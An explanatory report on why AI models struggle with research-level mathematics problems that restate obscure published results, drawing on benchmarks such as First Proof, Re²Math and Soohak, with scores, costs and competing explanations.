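# Why AI models fail on research mathematics that restates little-known results

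## What it means for a research problem to restate known results

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time after training on an enormous body of human writing, including research papers, textbooks, lecture notes and forum answers. A current model has processed far more mathematics than any person could read in a lifetime, yet such models have often failed on questions that published theorems already answer. A model that can state a theorem when asked for it by name may still fail on a problem that the theorem settles if the problem is worded differently.

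*TREAT* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) measured a simple version of this failure. The study took 160 named theorems that all its models reported knowing, rewrote the central condition of each in six equivalent forms, and asked six models to name the theorem. GPT-5.4 Pro did best, naming the theorem correctly for 60.73% of the 960 items. This figure depends on the models' self-reports being accurate. The rewriting was also rather mechanical. For example, "a ≤ b" might become "there is an s ≥ 0 with b = a + s". Two research fields don't usually come to describe the same thing differently in this way.

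A reformulation problem is one whose answer follows from published results once somebody translates the problem into their vocabulary. The difficult cases involve obscure literature, meaning published work that few later texts cite, restate or explain.

### Hexagons and brackets

There are 14 ways to cut a regular hexagon into triangles by drawing diagonals that do not cross. There are also 14 ways to write four opening and four closing brackets in a row so that they balance, as in (())()() but not )(()()(). The first problem is about geometry and the second might come up in a programming course, but a rule matches each way of cutting the hexagon with exactly one balanced row of brackets.

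The corners of the hexagon are numbered 1 to 6 in order, and the side from 1 to 6 is the base. In any triangulation, exactly one triangle has the base as a side, and its third corner is 2, 3, 4 or 5. That triangle leaves a smaller polygon on each side of it, where a single edge counts as a polygon with nothing left to cut. A nonempty balanced string has the form (A)B, where the brackets around A are the first bracket and its match, and A and B are shorter balanced strings, possibly empty. A describes how to cut the polygon between corner 1 and the third corner, and B describes how to cut the polygon between the third corner and corner 6. Each bracket pair stands for one triangle, so the sizes of A and B determine the third corner. The same rule applies to the smaller polygons until nothing is left to cut. The string ()()()() gives the hexagon with all three diagonals drawn from corner 6,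 and (((()))) gives the one with all three drawn from corner 1.

The same split gives both counts. A square has 2 triangulations and a pentagon has 5. Choosing corner 2 as the third corner leaves an edge and a pentagon, which gives 5 ways. Corner 3 leaves a triangle and a square, which gives 2. By symmetry, corners 4 and 5 give 2 and 5, so the total is 5 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 14. For the brackets, A contains 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the three remaining pairs and B contains the rest, which gives the same sum. In general, the number of arrangements of n triangles, or of n bracket pairs, is the nth Catalan number, (2n choose n)/(n + 1). For n = 4 that is 70/5 = 14.

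Mathematicians reached these numbers through different problems. Leonhard Euler drew the smallest cases by hand, calculated the hexagon's 14 triangulations without diagrams and conjectured the formula, as *The Convergence of the Catalan Number Generating Function* (2015) recounts. Johann Segner, to whom Euler later suggested the problem, published the recursive split in 1758 but made a numerical mistake further along the sequence. *History of Catalan numbers* (2014) takes the mistake as a sign that Euler had kept the formula from Segner. Eugène Catalan was studying bracket sequences in the 1830s, according to Theorem of the Day, and Richard Stanley has since collected 214 interpretations of the same numbers. To a reader who knows only the work on brackets, the polygon problem looks new, but a dictionary that translates polygons into brackets lets that reader look up the answer.

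Catalan numbers are among the best-known objects in combinatorics. A research-level example is a problem that Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov contributed to First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on mathematicians' own unpublished problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) prints the problem with the contributors' comments. A total weight of 1 is divided into pieces, and each piece is kept independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the probability of keeping a weight of at least p is itself at least p.

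This is a question in probability, and a conjecture about sums of real numbers, named after Manickam, Miklós and Singhi, helps answer it. The conjecture is that if n real numbers have a non-negative sum and n ≥ 4k, then at least (n−1 choose k−1) of the sets of k numbers also have a non-negative sum. That is exactly a fraction k/n of all such sets. If p = k/n, the conjecture is therefore that a random set of k numbers has a non-negative sum with probability at least p, which is the form of the original question. One way to connect the two is to put each piece of weight into one of n boxes at random and keep the contents of k boxes. Each piece is then kept independently with probability k/n, and applying the conjecture to the weight in each box minus 1/n gives the inequality. Mathematicians have proved the conjecture only in part, so Milojević and Sudakov used a weaker theorem by Pokrovskiy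 and obtained the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. By their account, seeing the connection mattered more than working out the argument.

### The steps of a solution

Solving a problem of this sort involves five pieces of work, and a solver can fail at any of them.

1. Get hold of the published result, from memory or by search.
2. See that it matches the problem.
3. Check that its hypotheses hold. The count of 14 needs a convex hexagon; if one corner points inwards, some diagonals fall outside the shape and the number drops.
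4. Adapt it. If the question asks only for triangulations that use the diagonal from corner 1 to corner 3, that diagonal cuts off a triangle and leaves a pentagon, so the answer is 5.
5. Write a complete proof.

Search does not remove the second step, because it depends on wording, and the two statements are worded differently. For example, set theory defines the identity map as the map that sends every element a to itself, while category theory defines it, without mentioning elements, as an arrow that changes nothing when composed with other arrows. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (Ye, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used 270 pairs of equivalent statements like these to test embedding models, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that software can find related text quickly. The models mostly grouped statements by vocabulary. Although the material came from a basic graduate curriculum,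 the best existing model, Octen-Embedding-8B, ranked the matching statement first only 25.0% of the time.

*Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) broke the use of literature into smaller steps. It gave models a published proof, cut off just before it uses an outside theorem. A model had to work out what was missing, phrase it as a search, choose a source and extract a theorem whose assumptions fitted. Any theorem that closed the gap counted, whether or not the original proof had cited it. In May 2026 the best model succeeded on 7.0% of the 200 test gaps. Models often returned a real theorem, from a real source, that did not close the gap. All the models were restricted to one frozen search tool instead of their own browsers, so the figure is not the success rate of a system with access to the whole web.

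Hypotheses need a separate step because many mathematical terms include conditions that a statement doesn't spell out. A vector space is a module whose scalars form a field, a number system in which one can divide by anything except zero. Every vector space has a basis. If "module" replaces "vector space", that sentence still reads well but is false, because the two-element group, treated as a module over the integers, has no basis. In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rewrite statements in the language of a more general neighbouring field. In 60.6% of the rewrites, the new statement covered more objects than the original. The model had changed the claim in each of these cases, but some of the wider statements are true, so the figure is not an error rate in the usual sense.

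These failures have four competing explanations. The first is poor coverage, meaning that the subfield appears too rarely or with too little variety in the model's training data for the model to have learned the result. The second is a missed connection, in which the model has learned the needed result, or could look it up, but does not recognize that it applies. The third is execution failure, in which the model finds the right result or strategy but produces a wrong or incomplete proof, for instance by skipping a hypothesis. The fourth is the test conditions, such as missing tools, a short time limit or faulty grading.

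### Stored but not recalled

A model can fail to produce a theorem that was in its training data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, so that the model gets better at predicting text. It does not store documents for the model to look up later. The model retains a theorem only as a tendency to continue certain passages in certain ways, and a question phrased unlike those passages may not trigger that tendency.

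In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test storage, they showed a model the original text up to the fact and had it continue the sentence or answer a question placed right after that text. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the surrounding text, in different phrasings and in both directions. For example, a model may recall that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club when the question names the band, but not when it names the club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Writing out their reasoning first let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Models stored rare facts nearly as often as popular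 ones but recalled them much less often.

These numbers may not apply to mathematics, because Wikipedia is probably among the best-covered text in training data, and a model may never have stored a lemma from a paper that hardly anyone cites. The study does establish that a wrong answer alone cannot show whether the model lacked the knowledge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) adds that in some cases a model gives the right answer only rarely, and further training can make that answer routine without supplying new facts.

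Some evidence suggests the same is true of theorems. In Mazdarani and Toxtli's test, which asks models to name disguised theorems, a plain second try at the ones it missed raised the overall score of Gemma 3 12B, a small model, from 52.81% to 60.83%. A second try with a hint about the area of mathematics raised it to 70.10%, and the hint did not lead the model to name a theorem for any of 960 false statements planted as traps. The larger Gemma 3 27B also gained from the hint, but it named a theorem for 329 of the traps, so a hint can encourage guessing as well as help a model recall a theorem.

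### Terms for describing a test

A model can use web search and papers in an open-book test but not in a closed-book test. This difference matters less when the source is hard to find. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, describes leading models such as GPT-5.4 as very familiar with the literature but poor at finding sources like private lecture notes, which human experts often use.

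Scores depend heavily on the kind of system tested and the date of the test. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that on First Proof's third batch of ten problems, in October 2026, the harness ProofCouncil got nine right, GPT-6 Astra got seven, and Humanize, an open-weight system, got none. A harness is software that calls one or more models many times, checks their work and assembles an answer. An open-weight model has publicly released parameters, so anyone can run it.

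Whether a model counts as having solved a problem also depends on the number of attempts. A model has solved a problem in k attempts if at least one of k independent runs gives the correct answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right one time in ten. A single run will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 20 runs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Contamination is the presence of a problem's solution, or something close to it, in the training data or online. It can make a model look better than it is but does not guarantee success. Scientific American reported that a proof sketch for one problem in First Proof's first batch was in an archived copy of its author's website, but that the models still failed to fill in the gaps.

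### Two kinds of test problem

Some tests consist of questions that mathematicians write from public literature. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), by Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, required the solutions to its hundred questions to rely only on publicly accessible results, so the results a model needs are public even when it fails. Such a set is meant to include reformulations of known results, as well as worked examples too long for a paper.

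Other tests use problems that the author has solved but whose solutions are not public when the models are tested. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose this design for *First Proof* because current systems are so good at searching the literature and translating questions that it is hard to tell solving from searching. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), contributors to the third batch held complete unpublished solutions, and each system had 24 hours to work on the ten problems without human help.

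A problem with an unpublished solution may still restate a known result, since the answer may follow from a paper that the author never saw. The organisers therefore screen problems before using them. For the second batch, contributors first tested their candidate problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of 30 minutes. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. Since this screening removes restated results that models recognise, a low score on the remaining problems cannot show that models are bad at recognising them.

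The screen also catches only the reformulations that the screening models recognise, so some problems close to the literature got through. One in computability theory took its contributors several days, but a referee said that an expert who knew two particular bodies of recent work could have done it in a few hours. Richard Schwartz built another as a variant of his published theorem on paper Möbius bands and worded it so that nobody could apply the theorem directly. Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating his published proof.

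Larry Guth's problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes is far from a restatement of known results. None of the four systems, including GPT-5.5 Pro, made substantial progress on it. Guth describes the main novelty of the solution as a new way to distinguish two similar problems, one of which was already solved. A system's failure to invent this method is weak evidence about whether it can recognise a known theorem in unfamiliar words. We can count a failure on an unpublished problem as a failure on a reformulation only after checking that the human solution relies mainly on a published result.

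## How often models fail on new research problems

Calculating a failure rate requires a fixed list of problems and a result for each one, and announcements of AI proofs rarely include either. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat a complaint from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao that people announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows how many problems a system tried. For unpublished problems, the main record that includes failures is First Proof, which tested AI systems on ten problems each in February, June and October 2026, with stricter rules each time. Only some of these research questions are reformulation problems.

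### February: ten questions and no referees

Eleven mathematicians set the first batch of questions, each contributing at most one from their own research, with a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most of the questions came from lemmas, the minor theorems that lead up to a larger result, because the team thought the larger results were beyond the systems of the time. Over a few weeks they tried about 20 questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, partly to find out what the models could and could not solve. Abouzaid and colleagues explain that they kept a question only if the models could understand it from a one-page statement and none had found an earlier answer that the question's author didn't know about.

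The team gave ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think the final ten questions on February 4 and 5, using one prompt that allowed web search and another that discouraged it. Nobody guided the models towards an answer. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that only the answers to the ninth and tenth questions were correct, and both questions turned out to be close to published work.

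"Two out of ten" slightly overstates how well a single run does, because the contributors commented on the best of several answers to each question. On the ninth question, some of the other runs wrongly reached the opposite conclusion. The team chose not to go back and forth with the models, though, and expected that it could have gotten better answers by doing so.

The team then published the questions and gave everyone about a week to try them before releasing the answers. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and did better. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) lists five attempts, on problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, as having a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had first counted six but withdrew its solution to problem 2 after reading First Proof's commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

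Those five are not comparable with the team's two. OpenAI was still training the model during the week. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, and later versions solved the rest. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. After experts read some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify them. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts by hand. OpenAI disclosed this and acknowledged that the process fell short of a controlled evaluation. The result suggests that the company's internal model was well ahead of its public one in February, but it doesn't show how many problems the model would have solved alone, in one run.

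First Proof did not grade outside submissions in February, and it had no way to check how much help people had given their systems. The organisers therefore decided to run the next test themselves.

### June: four systems and thirty referees

For the second batch, contributors needed a complete proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. They could share the problem with AI systems only through a service that stored none of their data, and they could not do paid work for AI companies until the end of September. They also wrote a statement in advance describing what was new in the proof, how it worked and how long it had taken them. A human expert refereed each proof before the test. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, a behind-the-scenes account, Gilbert recalls roughly 20 questions at the early stage.

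The screening in late April removed two problems that the literature already answered. The screening models, which were good ones, solved none of the ten problems in the June batch within the 30-minute limit, so the batch's failure rate is probably higher than the rate for research lemmas in general. The screening did not include GPT-5.5 Pro, the strongest OpenAI model then on sale, because contributors could not get it without data retention.

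First Proof accepted only public models, or harnesses that call public models and whose code it could publish. This rule excluded Google's Aletheia, which specialises in mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). The June scores therefore cover only systems a mathematician could buy at the time, and the companies may well have had better ones.

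First Proof ran four systems on its own cloud account. OpenAI entered GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt and no harness. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used mainly GPT-5.5 Pro, along with Gemini and Claude. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built another harness on GPT-5.5 Pro, and a Princeton team built one called Momus on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system received the ten problems in one file and had 24 hours to return ten written proofs, with no human contact and no limit on how much text the models could generate.

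About 30 referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5 to read the 39 solutions. The editors replaced the systems' names with random animal names and gave each solution to two or three specialists, who chose one of four verdicts:

- essentially flawless
- minor revisions
- major revisions
- reject

The first two grades count as a pass. When a referee could not decide between minor and major revisions, the editors suggested considering whether the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to make the repair without checking it afterwards. If so, the revisions were minor. A comprehensible and correct proof could not be graded below minor revisions because of bad writing or missing citations.

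ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six problems, the UCLA harness and GPT-5.5 Pro to five each, and Momus to one. The Princeton team found signs that timeouts had corrupted part of its run, so the figure for Momus may be too low. Across all four systems, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, including five judged essentially flawless, and the editors rejected 19 outright.

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading this as a 70% success rate, since no single system solved seven. The four systems were also not independent. The UCLA harness and GPT-5.5 Pro share a base model and passed on the same five problems.

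Press reports of these scores differ slightly. Castelvecchi gives ProofCouncil six. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives it "six or seven" and GPT-5.5 Pro "four to five", because some answers fell close to the pass mark. First Proof said in October that both systems had gained two problems since June, bringing ProofCouncil to nine and GPT-5.5 Pro to seven. That implies June scores of seven and five, but the published verdicts add up to six and five.

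Problem 6 most likely explains the difference for ProofCouncil. Errors from OpenAI's servers continued past the harness's time limit, so ProofCouncil submitted nothing for that problem. GPT-5.5 Pro alone received an "essentially flawless" on it, and ProofCouncil had done at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on every other problem, so Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have received the same rating. GPT-5.5 Pro's doubtful pass may be its solution to Problem 2, the only passing solution on which every referee noted a mathematical error or gap to correct. Six and five are the safer figures, because no referee read a ProofCouncil proof of Problem 6.

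How long a problem had taken people was a poor predictor of whether the systems would solve it. Problem 6 grew out of four to five months of work by its two contributors, and both systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro that submitted a proof got it right. Guth's problem about four-dimensional boxes took him about two weeks, at a third of his working time, and all four systems failed to solve it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems were not clearly harder, but tended to be further from anything in the literature. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team observed that the systems sometimes lacked one unexpected idea that the human proof used, and sometimes had the right outline but could not carry out the details.

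### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof with Rachel Ward, told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that one of the main findings of the June batch was how hard the solutions were to check. A specialist can need hours to refute a wrong proof, and in June there was no penalty for submitting one.

The third batch introduced negative scores. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, a blank answer scored 0, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting an answer raises a system's expected score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. Exposition and attribution (credit to earlier work) had separate scores. A proof with small errors that an expert could easily fix could still count as correct.

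The limit on the human proofs also rose, to 12 pages. First Proof ran five systems between October 2 and 5, again with 24 hours each and no human input, and 30 reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each system, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* gives the scores:

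| System | Main models | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem in this batch was solved by at least one system, including the one that ProofCouncil missed. In June, three problems were not solved by any system.

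Siege, a set of instructions that Anthropic supplied for its Claude model, submitted solutions to only five of the ten problems, and three were correct. Its score therefore reflects caution as well as ability. A harness can also do worse than a model it calls. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, got four problems right, while GPT-6 Astra got seven right with a single prompt.

### The open-weight result

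Humanize was the first system in the series to run on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released that summer. First Proof (2026) reported that all of Humanize's submissions contained major errors. The reviewers judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025 and one of the two that First Proof had tried in February.

That comparison puts a model from the summer of 2026 at least half a year behind the leading companies. In May, the research organisation Epoch AI had measured a lag of about four months across general benchmarks. First Proof concluded that the gap in research mathematics is substantially wider.

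A single score of zero is not enough to tell whether the model or the software around it was responsible. The systems also ran under different conditions, since GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean had web search and the other two did not. Lack of search is unlikely to be the main cause of the zero, though. A UCLA-led team later ran its own harness, Ansatz, on the same ten problems using GPT-6 Astra with all web access blocked, and recorded nine solved. Ansatz had some advantages, because a language model graded its answers and the team lifted the time limit on the two hardest problems. The run is still good evidence that a strong model could solve most of these problems without looking anything up.

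Bad luck is also unlikely to explain the score of zero. A system able to solve 30% of such problems would get none out of ten right only about 3% of the time, if its success on each problem is independent of the others. The claim that "AI" solved nine of ten research problems refers to one system, and a different system tested in the same week solved none.

### What the answers cost

First Proof published costs for the June and October batches. The last column below is the total cost divided by the number of correct answers, so it includes the money spent on failures.

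| Batch | System | Correct | Total cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| June | ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| June | UCLA harness | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| June | Momus | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 | $36 | $5 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 | $210 |
| October | Humanize | 0 | about $2,000 | – |

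OpenAI's model got two more problems right in October than in June, at less than a third of the cost. ProofCouncil also became cheaper, but in October its two extra correct answers over a single prompt still cost about $1,850.

A harness spends much of its money on problems it never solves. In June, ProofCouncil spent $1,945, or 61% of its total, on the three problems where its proofs failed. Guth's problem cost the most, at $951. A harness keeps calling models for as long as its internal checks find faults, so hopeless problems cost more than easy ones. ProofCouncil spent $44 on the combinatorial topology problem, which all four systems solved.

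More computation has since produced solutions to some of the June problems too. In September the UCLA-led team ran Ansatz on them with GPT-5.6 Sol and no web access. As in October, a language model graded the answers, counting nine as complete and the tenth as partial. Guth's problem was among the nine, but Ansatz failed on it in a first session of almost six hours and succeeded only after the team restarted the run without a time limit. The two sessions used about 281 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Milojević and Sudakov's problem used 322 million and was only partly solved. The human solutions had been public since June 10, so contamination is possible even without web access. These runs show what longer searches with newer models can produce, but their results should be kept separate from the refereed scores.

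### Ten problems at a time

The best result from a public model given a plain prompt rose from two problems solved in February to five in June and seven in October, while First Proof raised the limit on proof length from five pages to eight and then twelve. Because each batch had different problems and the grading also changed, *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the June and October results into one success rate. The February figure is even less reliable, since it takes the best of several answers and relies on the contributors' own reading of them.

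Ten problems is also a very small sample. A system that solves 70% of such problems on average would get five or fewer right in about 15% of batches of ten, and nine or ten right in another 15%. OpenAI's gain from five to seven could therefore be mostly luck in which problems came up. The change from two to seven is much too large to explain this way, because a model that solves one problem in five would get seven or more right less than once in a thousand batches.

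None of the three batches included a human comparison group. Each contributor had chosen and solved their own problem with no deadline, and nobody asked a mathematician to attempt all ten in 24 hours. OpenAI guessed that a university department with the right specialists could solve many of the February problems in a week. A score of seven is a 30% failure rate on problems that drew on the combined knowledge of a dozen or more experts, and we don't know what any one of those experts would have scored.

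Every First Proof problem also has a known proof of limited length. Adamczewski and Bloom removed that condition by choosing 68 problems of Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem and required solutions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. In October the same model had answered seven of First Proof's ten questions at an average of under $4 each. The Erdős problems are a harder and more selective sample, so the two scores don't measure the same ability, but they show how much a model's success depends on whether a short proof is already known to exist.

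First Proof plans its fourth batch for the first half of January 2027. It will test open-weight and frontier systems separately, because a set of problems hard enough to challenge GPT-6 Astra gives almost no information about a model that fails all of them. The organisers want the open-weight test to show how those systems fail.

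## First explanation: the subfield is too thin in the training data

Without search, a model can use a published theorem only if it learned the theorem in training or can prove it itself. Small subfields produce few papers, and later texts seldom restate their results, so a given lemma may appear in the training data once or not at all. In a July 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reposted, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, named a lack of training data as one of the likely obstacles to AI doing research mathematics on its own.

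If poor coverage in the training data causes the failures, models should fail more often when the result they need is rarer, and less often when someone gives them the source.

### Why rare facts are hard to recall

Most of the evidence about rare knowledge comes from outside mathematics. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) recounts two experiments from 2023 that established that models are less reliable on rare subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a factual question rose with the number of training documents that mentioned the question's subject. Mallen and colleagues found that models could answer reliably from memory only about popular subjects and had to retrieve documents for the rest.

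Smith and colleagues extended this to newer models by asking 38 of them for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of published works and others had fewer than 50. Software compared the title, authors, year and other details of each reference with bibliographic databases and gave it a score between 0 and 1. For 16 open-weight models of known size, this formula describes the average score:

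quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in quality across these models.

The proposed mechanism is interference. A model stores far more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap, and retrieving one also picks up traces of the others. In the simplest version, a fact with frequency f leaves a signal of strength f, and the noise from the other facts is about 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for storing facts. The model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the noise, so a fact that appears half as often needs a model with four times as many dimensions. The data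 fit this account, but they would also fit some others.

In the middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while ten times as much literature on a topic raised it by about 0.08. By these figures, a model ten times larger can reach the same quality on topics with roughly 600 times fewer publications. A small model may therefore do worse than a large one on rare topics even if both trained on the same text.

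*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at individual papers instead of topics. It reports that a model began to reproduce real references, instead of making up plausible ones, at about 90 citations, and reproduced them almost word for word from about 1,200. Most papers in a small mathematical subfield never get close to 90 citations. A lemma that appears in only one of them resembles what *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls a monofact, a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data. Larger models have not closed the gap between common and rare knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) likewise describes failures on rare, specialised knowledge that persist while average performance improves.

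Poor coverage can cause a failure even when the paper was in the training data. In the Wikipedia tests by Calderon and colleagues, recall was often more than 25 points lower for rare facts than for popular ones, although frontier models had stored nearly as many of the rare ones. A famous theorem appears in textbooks, lecture notes and forum answers, so at least one of its wordings probably resembles the question closely enough to trigger recall, whereas a lemma from a single paper has only its original wording.

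A model that cannot recall a lemma may still be able to prove it, whereas it has no way to work out most other facts it cannot recall, such as where a band first played. This may be part of why GPT-6 Astra, running in the Ansatz harness without web access, solved nine of First Proof's ten October problems.

### Soohak and the open-weight gap

People often use training-data coverage to explain why open-weight models do worse on research mathematics, as Kimi K3 did in First Proof. The main source for this idea is Soohak, a benchmark that a South Korean government project commissioned for a competition between AI developers. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 439 problems that 64 mathematicians wrote from scratch, although the paper's breakdown by career stage adds up to 68. The Challenge set has 340 problems at graduate or research level, and the other 99 are ill-posed. A companion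 set, Soohak-Mini, has 702 easier problems, from school olympiads to early graduate courses.

The paper came out in May 2026 and tested eleven models, all older than those in First Proof's October test. Each model tried every problem three times, and the table gives the average percentage correct.

| Model | Type | Mini | Challenge | Ill-posed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 71.7 | 30.4 | 41.4 |
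| GPT-5 | closed | 72.2 | 26.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | closed | 67.1 | 18.8 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | closed | 70.7 | 18.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 61.4 | 15.7 | 43.1 |
| Kimi 2.5 | open-weight | 66.1 | 13.9 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open-weight | 61.0 | 11.3 | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 51.4 | 10.4 | 26.6 |
| GLM-5 | open-weight | 63.1 | 9.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | open-weight | 56.2 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
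| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 40.9 | 5.7 | 27.6 |

On 124 of the Challenge problems, every model failed every attempt. The best open-weight model scored 6 points below the best closed model on Soohak-Mini, and less than half as much on the Challenge set. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions on standard graduate topics, found almost no gap. The open-weight Qwen3-Coder 30B scored 89.4%, against 90.6% for GPT-5 and 90.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Differences in training-data coverage would produce this pattern, because open-weight models would keep up on well-documented topics and fall behind on obscure ones.

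The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* reported that the Soohak team blamed the gap on open-weight models' lack of training coverage in niche areas. The current version of the paper does not give this reason. It suggests only that open-weight systems transfer less reliably to unpublished and research-adjacent mathematics. An appendix does link failures to training data, but for language models in general. Son and colleagues inferred this link from interviews with contributors, who had found it easier to write problems the models could not solve when the relevant mathematics was missing from accessible papers, scattered across niche sources or behind paywalls. The team did not measure how often the needed results appeared in any model's training data.

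The interviews are still some evidence. Contributors had a good reason to find out what models were bad at, because they earned between $36 and $3,623 per accepted problem, with more for problems that beat stronger models. Several built problems from niche research papers. One said that in an earlier project in 2025, a single paper could be enough for a hard problem. As models got better at searching, this worked less well, and a Challenge problem increasingly had to combine ideas from several specialised papers.

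Other contributors relied on what they called folklore, arguments that a specialist could work out from standard facts but that nobody has published as a theorem. One such problem is to find how many copies of a standard four-dimensional space must be joined together to contain a particular three-dimensional one. Its contributor thought the solution required strengthening a known proof in a way that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. A model that fails this problem may still have learned everything published on the subject.

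### How the problems were chosen

The way the team selected problems explains part of the gap. A problem submitted through the project's own system entered the Challenge set only if every member of a panel of large open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, had failed on it. Two of those models appear in the results table. The team deliberately did not screen problems against the top closed models.

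Suppose two models can each solve 30% of a pool of problems, and their successes are independent. If the organisers keep only the problems the first model failed, the second still solves 30% of them, while the first scores close to zero because it solves only those it happens to get right on a later try. The test makes the first model look much worse, although the two are equally good. The effect in Soohak is weaker because 112 of the 340 Challenge problems came from another collection, ScienceBench, and were not screened this way. Kimi 2.5 is a fairer comparison because the paper does not list it among the screening models, but it may well fail on the same problems as other open-weight models.

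Closed models also didn't always score higher than open-weight ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower on the Challenge set than Kimi 2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and there is no obvious reason to think that Anthropic's training data contained less mathematics. Companies' models also differ in size, post-training and how long they reason, so training-data coverage alone can't explain a gap between two of them.

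Two models scored higher when given more room to reason, with no new training data. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 11.3% to 18.3% on the Challenge set when the team increased its reasoning effort and let it write five times as much. Qwen3-235B rose from 8.0% to 13.6% with the longer limit alone. These gains show that the models already had what they needed for some of the problems they had failed. They may still have stored rare theorems only weakly, since longer reasoning can bring back facts that a model cannot recall directly.

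Specialist knowledge may also matter less on Soohak than its "research-level" label suggests. Five teams of five people attempted 79 of the problems, 30 of them from the Challenge set, in about four and a half hours with internet search but no AI. Together they solved 50.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 60.8%. A team of PhD-level researchers did worse than the best undergraduate teams. Son and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, which favours people with contest training, and to the range of topics, which gives a narrow specialist little advantage.

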